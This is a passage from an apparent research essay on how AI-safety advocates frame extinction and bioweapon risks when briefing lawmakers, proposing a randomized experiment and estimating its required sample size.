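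Torres's briefing for congressional offices shows that it is possible to give both reasons, but not how doing so compares with giving only one.

None of the message tests paired extinction with a more accepted concern. Trippenbach and his colleagues tested 18 messages, each with a single theme. Social Change Lab scored each harm separately, and none of Hoes and Gilardi's groups read about both kinds of risk. The low scores for extinction are therefore weak evidence of what happens when an advocate mentions it after a reason the audience already accepts.

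Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to hear about bioweapons alone, extinction alone, or both in either order. They should ask about support for each clause of the bill as well as the whole, since an argument can raise support for testing without raising support for limits on AI development. Some weeks later, they should tell everyone what the speaker feared most and ask again. This would show whether people who heard that fear at the start are more likely to keep supporting the bill than those who learn of it later.

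Researchers could run the first part of such a test on a large scale. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment with Extinction Rebellion that compared different advertisements among more than 350,000 Facebook users. There are far fewer lawmakers to test. If half would sign after one kind of briefing and 35% after another, researchers would need about 340 lawmakers, split evenly between the two, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March across all the countries where it works. Several organisations could pool their meetings, though they would first have to agree to choose at random which meetings open with extinction.
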